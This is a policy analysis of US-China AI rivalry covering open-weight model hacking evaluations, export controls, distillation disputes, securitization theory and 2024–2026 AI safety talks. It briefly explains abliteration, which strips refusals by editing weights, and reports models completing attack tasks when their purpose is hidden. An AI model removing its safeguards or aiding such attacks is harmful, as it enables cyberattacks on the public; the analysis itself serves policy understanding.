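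Moonshot then tested what difference this had made. It gave the model the source code of programs such as the Linux kernel, a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and three attempts to take control of the program. A version trained without the removals succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version on 81%. Kimi K3 had managed 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Moonshot's filtering therefore undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. The company ran the test itself, but it would have had little reason to publish such an unflattering result if the filtering had worked better.

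The experiment shows that a developer can weaken one dangerous skill without ruining a model. The released version scored 65.7% on a test of programming agents, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. But the experiment also shows that hacking skill is hard to remove from a model that programs well, since hacking and programming require much of the same knowledge. Someone who downloads the weights could also train the model on the missing material.

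Moonshot says it does not want open models to extend the limits of what hackers can do, and it defends the release on the grounds that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It also argues that defenders need open models, for instance to check old software that nobody else reviews. Under the first argument, Moonshot can publish a stronger open model a few months after any American company releases a model that is better at hacking.

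### What evaluators found about safeguards

A closed model's developer can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes one such withdrawal. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. No government could get Kimi K3.1 Pro switched off in this way, because it is an open-weight model and other people have copies on their own machines.

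Open models depend on training that teaches them to refuse harmful requests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building a working attack, without saying the purpose was criminal, it refused none of them. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models CAISI tested. In tests by the safety organisation SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

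CAISI points out that these results understate the problem, because anyone with the weights can strip out the refusals. In a method called abliteration, an engineer compares the model's internal activity when it refuses and when it complies, finds the pattern that marks a refusal, and edits the weights to suppress it. In a joint November report with Moolenaar's committee, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost of removing safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing.

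The danger therefore depends mostly on what the model can do. In July, the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). They gave it 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best American models did so on 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network with no defenders, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 did complete the attack in one of ten attempts.

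That reassurance did not last long. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and held back its weights for two weeks because of its hacking ability. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai worked with selected security partners during the delay, then released the weights for anyone to use. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding in September that Z.ai's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

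Outsiders often cannot tell what safety testing a Chinese developer did before a release. Concordia AI, a research group that follows AI safety in China, looked at ten leading Chinese developers and found that five had published safety test results alongside any release in the past year. One set of results for one model was enough to count, so the other five had published none with any of their releases. They may have tested privately, but users and foreign governments cannot check those results. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, takes Concordia's finding as evidence that Chinese companies need better basic practices.

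### What chip controls can still affect

Chip controls still affect how much training Chinese companies can do. Z.ai wrote that "scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3", according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), and Moonshot improved Kimi K3 in the same way. Both companies' models recently got better at hacking because the companies used more compute to train a model they already had. A company with fewer chips would have had to train less or take longer. Neither case shows how much time the controls add, because Moonshot has not disclosed how much compute it used, and Z.ai made its progress even though the Entity List restricts its American supplies.

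The controls also limit how many customers a Chinese company can serve. Moonshot said in July that demand for Kimi K3 was pushing its chips to their limit, according to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The shortage costs Moonshot money and slows the spread of its own service, but because the model's weights are open, other companies can run it on chips that Moonshot cannot buy. A shortage may even encourage companies to release their weights, since a company that already has to turn customers away loses less by doing so.

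Once the weights are public, chip controls have almost no effect on misuse. Kimi K3's weights are 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast. An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten of them can barely hold the model, and ten is far too few to come under the American rule on rented chips. A criminal could also pay someone else to run the model. UK AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models it used as a benchmark.

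### The dispute over distillation

A developer can also learn from a rival's model without having its weights. In distillation, the developer sends a stronger model many thousands of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The training still takes chips, but the developer avoids much of the computing and research the rival needed to produce good answers.

In July 2026 the US government accused Moonshot of secretly distilling an Anthropic model to make Kimi K3, and of using banned Nvidia chips (OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026)). Forkast reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, called it "large-scale, covert industrial distillation". The House Homeland Security Committee concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities taken from American models through fake accounts and networks that hide where requests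 come from.

If the committee is right, chip controls miss the main way Chinese companies catch up, and American developers can do more by guarding their own services. Anthropic has begun to do so. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes measures from October that stop users from editing the record of a conversation to get the model to reveal its reasoning.

Distillation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. A model trained this way learns only from another model's answers, and the American companies' public models refuse much of what a hacker would ask. The Decoder suggests that distillation may be why Kimi K3 did so badly on the hardest attacks. Three months later K3.1 Pro was far better at hacking, and Moonshot credits its own training exercises. The accusation about banned chips also fits poorly with the committee's conclusion, because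 a company that could rely on copied answers would have less need to break the law for chips.

### Two opposite conclusions

One conclusion is that export controls no longer improve safety, so Washington needs to deal with Chinese developers directly. An essay in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that denying AI to rivals keeps the United States ahead. If a dangerous model can come from Beijing whatever Washington does, only the developers deciding whether to publish it can prevent its release. Z.ai's delay and Moonshot's filtering show that developers will make some sacrifices for safety. But both companies eventually published, and engagement has yet to persuade either of them to keep a dangerous model closed.

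One can also draw the opposite conclusion, that export controls matter more than ever. If users can remove an open model's safeguards and nobody can recall the copies, the last chance to intervene comes before the model exists, and chips are the training input that Washington can most easily withhold. Suppose dangerous hacking skills would reach open models four months after closed ones without export controls, and seven months after with them. The controls would then give defenders three extra months to repair their software with each new generation of models.

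That argument is sound, but its strength depends on how many extra months the controls provide, which irreversibility does not determine. Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without the controls, but Raschka provides a rough upper limit on the delay. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, matches a level that closed models had reached 177 days earlier. If no Chinese open model existed, the gap on his index would therefore be at most 177 days instead of 93. Even a perfect embargo would have gained defenders at most about twelve weeks, unless Washington also stopped American companies from publishing weights.

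A twelve-week lead would help against hackers, since software companies can often fix a flaw in days. It would help much less against an engineered pathogen, because vaccines and stockpiles take longer to prepare. The lead would also easily cover a pause by developers like OpenAI's eleven days in September, but not the halt of several months to a year that Paul Christiano recommends for fixing security, at least if unreleased models don't extend the lead.

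*Export Controls Are AI Safety* proposes keeping the controls while also talking to the Chinese, with different organisations doing each. This division works for private researchers, but in official talks Chinese negotiators face the same government that withholds the chips. The controls may well improve safety somewhat, but presenting them as a safety measure invites Beijing to suspect that other safety measures are also meant to hold it back.

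### Proposals to ban Chinese models

US officials have also considered limiting Americans' use of Chinese models. In 2025 the Commerce Department looked at adding several Chinese AI companies to the Entity List. In July 2026 officials discussed using procurement rules and security warnings to discourage companies from using Chinese models, according to ChinaTechNews. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese model makers (SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026)). Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models, according to Lawfare.

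Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says that by September Washington had debated a ban and declined it. Zhou found in mid-October that the government had not put any of the companies on the Entity List over distillation either, though limits on government purchases were gaining support. China's commerce ministry was still worried enough to declare a few days later that it firmly opposed sanctions on Chinese AI companies (Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026)). MacCarthy expected the debate to revive in November, when a scandal weakened Nvidia, one of the main defenders of open models.

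Supporters of restrictions have reasons besides misuse. The House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese models with Huawei's telephone equipment. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later spent $5 billion to replace it. Models are harder to trace than equipment because a company can alter one, rename it and build it into another product. The committee recommends, among other things, developing an American alternative, finding out which models businesses are running, and punishing distillation.

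A ban might reduce that dependence, but it would do little about misuse. The committee describes break-ins at several South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. An American ban would not bind such an attacker. The Entity List wouldn't either, since it restricts what Americans supply to a company, not what they download from it. CAISI got GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face while the model's developer, Z.ai, was on the list.

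Banning American open models as well would close the gap that Ergo illustrates, but Just Security argues that this would push the rest of the world towards Chinese ones. Tech Policy Press opposes a ban but argues that open models should go through the same risk review as closed ones. For a Chinese model, the review could at most decide which American companies may host it, because the weights would already be public.

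### Why Beijing values openness

China's government promotes open models as national policy. The State Council, its cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to the House Homeland Security Committee. The committee also quotes researchers at a state academy who recommend cheap exports of technology that foreign users will find hard to give up. State funds and subsidised computing help Chinese companies sell their services at prices that American companies struggle to match.

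Open models also let Beijing contrast itself with Washington. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that China presents the organisation to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of leaving it to a few American companies. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". A country that cannot buy many chips or afford American services benefits from a free Chinese model, whatever Beijing's motives.

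A limit on publishing weights would therefore hurt China more than the United States, whose leading companies keep their best models closed anyway. That loss belongs in *c* in the payoff formula, because openness is worth most to Beijing while Washington is restricting technology and Beijing can offer an alternative. But Beijing may not always favour openness. The House committee notes that some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate licences, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. It might do so to protect a commercial lead or to keep dangerous abilities from spreading, and the second reason would become stronger if hackers used a Chinese model to attack Chinese banks.

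## Securitization: when safety and denial are both justified as national security

Securitization means presenting a matter as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures become acceptable. American and Chinese officials have both done this with AI, citing the fear that the rival country will pull ahead and the fear that the technology itself will cause a disaster. Either fear can lead a government to propose limits on chips, so the other government has to guess which one is behind the proposal.

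### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security* (1998). They treat security as a type of politics that can cover almost any subject, including migration and the environment. Someone with authority declares that a danger threatens the survival of something people value, usually the nation. The issue becomes securitized only when "the audience accepts it as such" (quoted from the book in *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of later research). Once the audience accepts it, the government can take steps that people would normally resist, such as acting in secret or overriding established rules.

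In his 1995 essay *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver compares calling something a security problem to making a promise, since in both cases saying the words performs the act. He argues that the claim is so powerful because a threat to a state's survival has to come first. If the state does not survive, "all other questions will become irrelevant".

Desecuritization returns an issue to normal bargaining, and Buzan and his co-authors prefer it in the long run. Hansen (2012), in *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, identifies four ways it can happen. Rivals may stabilize their conflict enough to stop treating every dispute as an emergency. They may resolve the threat, a new threat may take its place, or the powerful may keep the issue out of public debate.

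### American claims about China's lead

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Economic Club of New York on 23 June 2026 that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us". He ranked this above safety and job losses (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Wæver had described security claims in almost exactly these terms three decades earlier.

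The exceptional measures are the export controls, which stop American companies from selling to willing buyers. Washington has justified them mainly by the military uses of advanced chips.

The audience has only partly accepted the claim. *'Securitization' revisited* separates moral support from a formal mandate. In 2003, for example, Tony Blair won Parliament's vote for invading Iraq without persuading the British public. An American president already has legal power over exports but still needs companies and allies to cooperate. Both protested the AI Diffusion Rule, and the Trump administration dropped it.

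President Trump does not always talk or act as if the country's survival were at stake. Turkel notes in *AI, National Security, and the Global Technology Race* that he called DeepSeek's success a "wake-up call" for American technology companies, which is how people talk about a strong competitor. In securitization theory's terms, his later deal over the H200 returned that chip to ordinary bargaining. The three chip bills before Congress would make such deals harder.

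In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) studied 25 American texts by government bodies, technical experts and news organisations. They distinguish the language of threat, used to name an enemy and demand urgent action, from the language of risk, used to look for causes of harm and propose precautions. A 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, mentioned China 696 times. Of the theme labels the researchers gave to passages in that report, 10.67% were for militarization and 3.34% for regulation. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, 1.60% were for militarization and 20.32% for regulation.

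Each institution seems to use the language that suits its job, but a document's language is a poor guide to a government's policy. Biden's executive order on AI discussed risk in careful terms, yet he signed it on 30 October 2023, less than three weeks before his administration's tighter chip export controls took effect.

### Chinese claims about AI and about American controls

China's 2017 development plan called AI a "major strategic opportunity", according to *China's AI Development Trajectory* (Bartley, 2025). By November 2023, China's Ministry of State Security was warning that AI could bring data theft, cyberattacks, and economic and military dangers (Akin Gump, *National Security Challenges Raised by Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

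*Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Zeng, 2021) argues that the central government uses security language to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Beijing needs their money and effort, even though they do not vote on the policy. Some companies have been reluctant, and officials had to press them to buy Chinese chips even after allegations of a "backdoor" in Nvidia's H20.

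China and the United States also differ in what they seek to protect. In *ChatGPT as a security threat* (2025), Zeng finds that ChatGPT's success made Beijing worry both about falling behind the United States and about the Communist Party's control over ideas. An AI system that answers political questions freely could seem dangerous to the Party even if it worked perfectly and no foreign government was involved.

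At the same time, Beijing objects when Washington invokes security. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control but opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above that of others. Thorbecke quotes these remarks and reports a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, that AI safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. The state newspaper Global Times had already dismissed American warnings about Chinese AI as recycled containment in March 2025, in *US 'China AI threat' narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* (2025).

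Xi was asking for desecuritization, but only of the American controls. His own "holistic" concept of national security, which he announced in 2014, covers the economy, culture and technology as well as defence. His remarks still leave room for cooperation, because he accepted that AI could be dangerous and objected to one country using security as a reason to restrict others.

### Two threats in one vocabulary

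The two fears have been entangled in American policy from the start. According to The Cairo Review, the idea of controlling AI through chips grew partly out of research on how anyone might misuse the technology, and the focus narrowed to China in 2021 and 2022. The essay also cites Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, who warned in 2017 that a race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes" but by 2025 firmly supported winning it. Someone can sincerely hold both fears, so Beijing cannot infer a proposal's purpose from who supports it.

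In his June speech, Bessent said the Chinese were willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead, "so we have to stay ahead". On that reasoning, chip controls help keep the safety talks going. A Chinese official could equally conclude that Washington sees the talks as a benefit of holding China back.

Translation adds to the confusion, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, measured which words appear in the same 15-word stretches as these terms in official texts from 2023 to 2025. *Anquan* was most closely associated with "stability", and the American "safety" with "robustness" and "reliability". They conclude that the two governments regulate different things under one name, and that technical adjustments alone cannot align their rules.

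The evidence is too thin for such a strong conclusion. "Robustness" and "reliability" each seem to occur only once in the American texts, because each falls into exactly 15 overlapping stretches, the number a single occurrence produces. Both governments also care about who gets the same Nvidia chips, whatever they mean by safety. This weakens Guo and Zhang's argument that the governments cannot be competing over a single asset if they are not governing the same thing.

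A more basic difficulty is the security dilemma, in which a state acts to protect itself, other states cannot tell whether the action is defensive or offensive, and their precautions leave everyone less secure (Critical Legal Thinking, *Key Concept*, 2025). A proposal to limit AI can start the same cycle.

Suppose Beijing thinks it equally likely that Washington mainly fears AI or mainly wants to hold China back. If Washington would propose inspecting Chinese data centres 60% of the time with either motive, the proposal should not change Beijing's 50% estimate. If Washington instead offers equal inspections in both countries, Beijing might expect that offer 60% of the time from a government that mainly fears AI, but only 10% of the time from one that mainly wants to hold China back. Beijing should then put the chance that Washington mainly fears AI at 0.30 ÷ 0.35, or about 86%. If it thinks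 a government that wants to hold China back would make the offer 30% of the time, perhaps to learn about Chinese chips, the chance is only 67%. A safety proposal is therefore most convincing when a government that only wanted to stay ahead would not make it.

The rival's lead is also easier to present as a threat than AI itself. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritization and Security Constellations*, argue that states readily cast each other as threats, while it is harder to find an audience for warnings on behalf of all humanity. Wæver's earlier essay adds that security politics has traditionally concerned one side imposing its will on another, which fits pollution poorly because nobody intends it. Nobody intends AI accidents either. An AI system that escaped control might pursue its own goals, but politicians have far more practice warning voters about a foreign government.

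### Nuclear weapons as a test

Rival states can cooperate on something they treat as a threat to survival, as Washington and Moscow did on nuclear weapons. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a supposed Soviet lead in missiles and signed the test ban in 1963. In between, the Cuban missile crisis had vividly shown both governments what nuclear war would mean. Both intensely feared each other and nuclear weapons, and their fear of the weapons helped produce the agreement.

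An earlier negotiation, over atomic energy, failed. In June 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working. The Soviet Union, still three years from its first test, wanted the American bombs destroyed first. Each side could describe its position as a way to save the world from atomic war, but Moscow saw the American plan as a way to stop it from building a bomb.

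Officials treated the bomb as a threat to survival both in 1946, when the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on controlling it, and in 1963, when they agreed to a partial test ban. By 1963 the Soviet Union had its own arsenal, and the ban let it keep improving its warheads. This suggests withholding a technology blocks agreement more than calling it a threat to survival does. But Stalin's death and the missile crisis, which frightened both governments, may also have made agreement easier.

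Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that national security can be a first step towards cooperation. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, partly to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, before countries negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention. Similarly, a government that feared a terrorist attack at home might require AI developers to stop their models from helping with pathogens, which would protect people abroad too. Protecting model weights from Chinese spies would also keep them from criminals. The two researchers expect securitization to do harm when governments prioritize beating the rival over reducing the shared danger.

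Wæver developed desecuritization by studying détente, the easing of the Cold War in Europe. West Germany and its allies accepted the existing order in the East to give Eastern rulers less excuse to treat every contact with the West as a threat. Washington could similarly promise not to use what it learns from safety inspections to design new chip controls. But Wæver wrote, in a passage Hansen quotes, that détente was possible only "when the fundamental structure is stable". The balance in AI shifts with each new generation of models, so a promise that suits both sides today might not suit them in a year.

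### Whether the framing blocks cooperation or decides who conducts it

Bessent agreed to open the AI dialogue in the same month that he said nothing else would matter if China won, so alarming language about a Chinese lead does not rule out all cooperation. But talks and accident warnings require few concessions, so this example does not show whether such language would prevent a limit on AI training.

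The framing may instead affect who runs the talks. Bessent calls himself one of the "point people" on AI policy, and his department helped direct and write the November rule on rented chips. The person seeking Chinese cooperation on safety therefore also helps deny China computing power. This overlap could help Washington coordinate its policies, but it gives Beijing another reason to see safety proposals as attempts to deny it technology. The overlap may not result from securitization at all, since Bessent also manages the wider economic relationship and might have led the talks anyway.

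An observer could tell the two effects apart only if the language changed while the controls stayed the same. Suppose American officials stopped describing China's lead as a threat to survival but kept every chip rule. If Beijing then accepted inspections it had previously refused, the framing had been blocking cooperation. If technical experts took over from political officials but Beijing still refused the same terms, the framing had only determined who negotiated. The obstacle may instead be the controls themselves, in which case Beijing would accept more if Washington relaxed them, even if American officials kept talking about China as before.

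Washington's H200 offer included no safety terms, so Beijing's cool response is little evidence of how it would view such terms. The response does show that Beijing's distrust can persist after a particular restriction is lifted.

Washington could test on a small scale whether safety cooperation can be kept separate from the technology contest by having CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, handle technical discussions while leaving the chip rules unchanged. Chinese officials might still be wary, because the same department enforces the export controls.

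## What the two governments kept apart in their talks, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials have been trying since 2024 to discuss the risks of AI without negotiating over chips. They could keep the two subjects apart by leaving chips off the agenda, assigning the AI talks to different officials, or holding those talks on a separate timetable. By the end of November 2026, they had managed only to keep chips off the agenda.

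### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, and Yang Tao of the foreign ministry led the Chinese one. American officials had said beforehand that their policies for protecting technology were not up for negotiation. The Chinese delegation protested against the American restrictions anyway, and the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI. The two sides issued no joint statement. In Beijing that August, Biden's national security adviser discussed a second round, but it never took place.

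At the United Nations in 2024, the United States and China each co-sponsored the other's nonbinding resolution on AI. The American resolution, in March, was about safe and trustworthy systems, and the Chinese one, in July, about helping poorer countries develop AI.

Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had suspended arms control talks four months earlier over American arms sales to Taiwan, so it was willing to address one nuclear danger while refusing to discuss its arsenal. But the statement required little of either side. The United States had made a similar commitment in its 2022 nuclear policy review, and nothing suggests that China planned to leave the decision to a machine. The leaders did not agree on any way to verify that the other side kept humans in control.

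### The two-year gap

The talks lapsed after President Trump took office in January 2025. In February his administration declined to sign a declaration that China signed at an AI summit in Paris. In July the two governments published rival plans, in which Washington called for countering Chinese influence in international bodies and Beijing proposed a new organisation for AI cooperation. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea that October, Xi listed AI, telecom fraud and infectious diseases among the subjects on which they could work together, Fortune (2025) reported.

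Chip policy does not explain the gap well. Trump's decision in December 2025 to let China buy the H200 eased one of Beijing's grievances, but the two governments did not agree to new AI talks for another five months. Chow reports that by then concern had risen in both countries because of the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model, released in April 2026.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, just after his administration had taken several hostile steps. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists among them sanctions on three Chinese satellite imagery companies and a White House memo accusing Chinese groups of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI. The leaders still agreed to a new round of government talks on AI safety. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, credited the summit with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework", while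 *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists, called the promise of the new channels uncertain. Two months later the governments had announced few details.

### The September talks and the incident channel

On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). He presented this as a means of communication, not a treaty. Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen.

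Bessent told CNBC the next day that he wanted the two sides to agree on how to handle the main risks, including AI agents that escape control and attacks by non-state groups. He blamed OpenAI's management for the July break-in at Hugging Face and said that AI companies could slow down whenever they liked, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026). On that view, each company decides whether to hold back, and governments need only warn each other when something goes wrong.

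China treated the meeting as part of the trade talks. The official account in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in one sentence at the end of a report on economic issues. On 24 September the commerce ministry announced that He and Bessent had held a "first dialogue" on AI within the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism (CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026)). The ministry was evidently not counting the Geneva talks, where diplomats had led the Chinese side. It would continue to use the trade mechanism for follow-up work, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

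At the White House the same day, Xi said the two countries compete in AI but have even more reason to cooperate. He wanted them to use their strengths "rather than guarding against each other" (Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026)). Export controls are an obvious example of guarding against a rival, though Xi did not mention them.

By 26 September both governments had published the results of the visit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are nearly identical:

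| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text keeps the usual term. The difference is harmless if both sides mean the same systems. Neither text defines an incident, which matters more. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found on 17 November that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would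 happen after an alert.

The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

In a speech on 10 November at a National Committee on US-China Relations dinner in New York, Bessent described his plans for the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also discussed tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, Chinese purchases of American crops, and a new board for investment disputes. He said the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's ambassador,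 Xie Feng, said at the same dinner that cooperation should be the main theme and that the two sides should manage their disagreements, according to Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026).

Two days later an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), supported the dialogue but said Washington was contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China.

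Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026) includes one sentence on AI from Xi's remarks, in which he called for the two countries to communicate and coordinate more to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. It also reports that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". They agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they also agreed on guardrails. That report is doubtful, because Xinhua's account mentions no such agreement and Trump spoke against AI regulation in Shenzhen that day.

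It is unclear whether the AI dialogue promised for November met as a separate session. On 13 November MacCarthy expected technical discussions before the leaders' meeting. On 24 November the Chinese news organisation Caixin still described the next round as due that month in a photo caption for Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), though the caption may simply have repeated the September plan. Abiri argued that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which suggests he did not consider the subject settled.

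No list of participants or results from a separate AI session appears to be public. He Lifeng and Bessent, the two officials in charge of the dialogue, were both in Shenzhen and could have discussed AI there without calling it a session. He Lifeng attended the leaders' meeting with Foreign Minister Wang Yi and two other senior officials, Cai Qi and Huang Kunming. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio sat beside Trump. The only confirmed result on AI is the general promise to cooperate.

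### The scandal at Nvidia

In the week of 12 November, the Commerce Department announced that it was completing its rule on rented chips. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met.

If the AI talks depended closely on the technology contest, this was a likely moment for them to collapse. Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote on 12 November that the scandal was "extinguishing already faint hopes for cooperation" on AI safety. MacCarthy, who quotes her, disagreed the next day. He expected Congress and the administration to tighten chip controls but did not think this would stop the dialogue.

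Events have so far supported MacCarthy, since the leaders met on schedule, discussed AI and promised to cooperate on it. But Thorbecke was writing about cooperation on safety, and a summit promise is weak evidence of that. If the November session never took place, the hopes she had in mind may have faded even though neither government broke off the talks.

The two governments had also taken earlier steps on AI at about the same time as new restrictions or accusations:

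| Step on AI | What else happened |
|---|---|
| Geneva talks, 14 May 2024 | Washington announced higher tariffs on Chinese chips and electric cars the same day |
| Lima statement, 16 November 2024 | The US restricted sales of memory and chipmaking tools on 2 December, and China banned gallium and germanium sales to the US a day later |
| Beijing summit, May 2026 | A White House memo had accused Chinese groups of stealing American AI |
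| Incident channel, September 2026 | The US had accused Moonshot of secret distillation and threatened sanctions in July |
| Shenzhen meeting, 19 November 2026 | The rule on rented chips took effect the same day |

Each of these steps went ahead despite the dispute listed beside it. The list would be less impressive if it included meetings that never happened, such as the second round after Geneva. Still, the two governments can evidently discuss some AI issues despite new chip controls.

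Beijing also had reasons to keep talking that were unrelated to AI. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who called Trump "Xi's best option". She thinks Chinese officials blame the latest restrictions on divisions within the American administration, so they want to preserve Xi's relationship with the president and use it to prevent further restrictions. Beijing may therefore have kept discussing AI because it cared so much about chips, which would be issue linkage even though it looks like separation from outside.

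The AI talks' survival through November 2026 is weak evidence that they are insulated from other disputes, because relations between the leaders were warm. An observer might start by thinking it equally likely that the talks are insulated or that Beijing would drop them if the wider relationship stopped being useful. If insulated talks had a 95% chance of surviving a month like November, and dependent talks had an 85% chance because Beijing still valued the relationship, their survival should raise the observer's confidence in insulation from 50% to only about 53%. Surviving a rupture like the one over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan would raise it to about 90%, if insulated talks still had a 95% chance of lasting and dependent talks only 10%.

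### What leaving chips off the agenda achieved

Washington excluded chip controls from the AI talks in both 2024 and 2026, under presidents who otherwise disagreed about AI. This kept negotiators out of a dispute they could not have settled and let them agree on the incident channel within a week of Bessent's proposal. But Beijing has accepted the exclusion only in practice. Chinese officials in Geneva protested against the controls, and state media still describe them as incompatible with cooperation.

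The exclusion also limits what the talks can achieve. Negotiators who cannot discuss chips would struggle to design a limit on training. They could still discuss testing methods and warnings, the subjects Bessent chose.

So far, the two governments have promised only to exchange views, set up a line for reporting incidents and keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons. None of these commitments restrains a contested capability, so no company has to train a smaller model or give up a chip. In the payoff formula, *c* is close to zero for all of them. The talks are therefore evidence against the broad claim that the two countries cannot cooperate on AI at all, but they don't show whether premises 3 and 4 are true, because those premises concern restraints that might change who is ahead.

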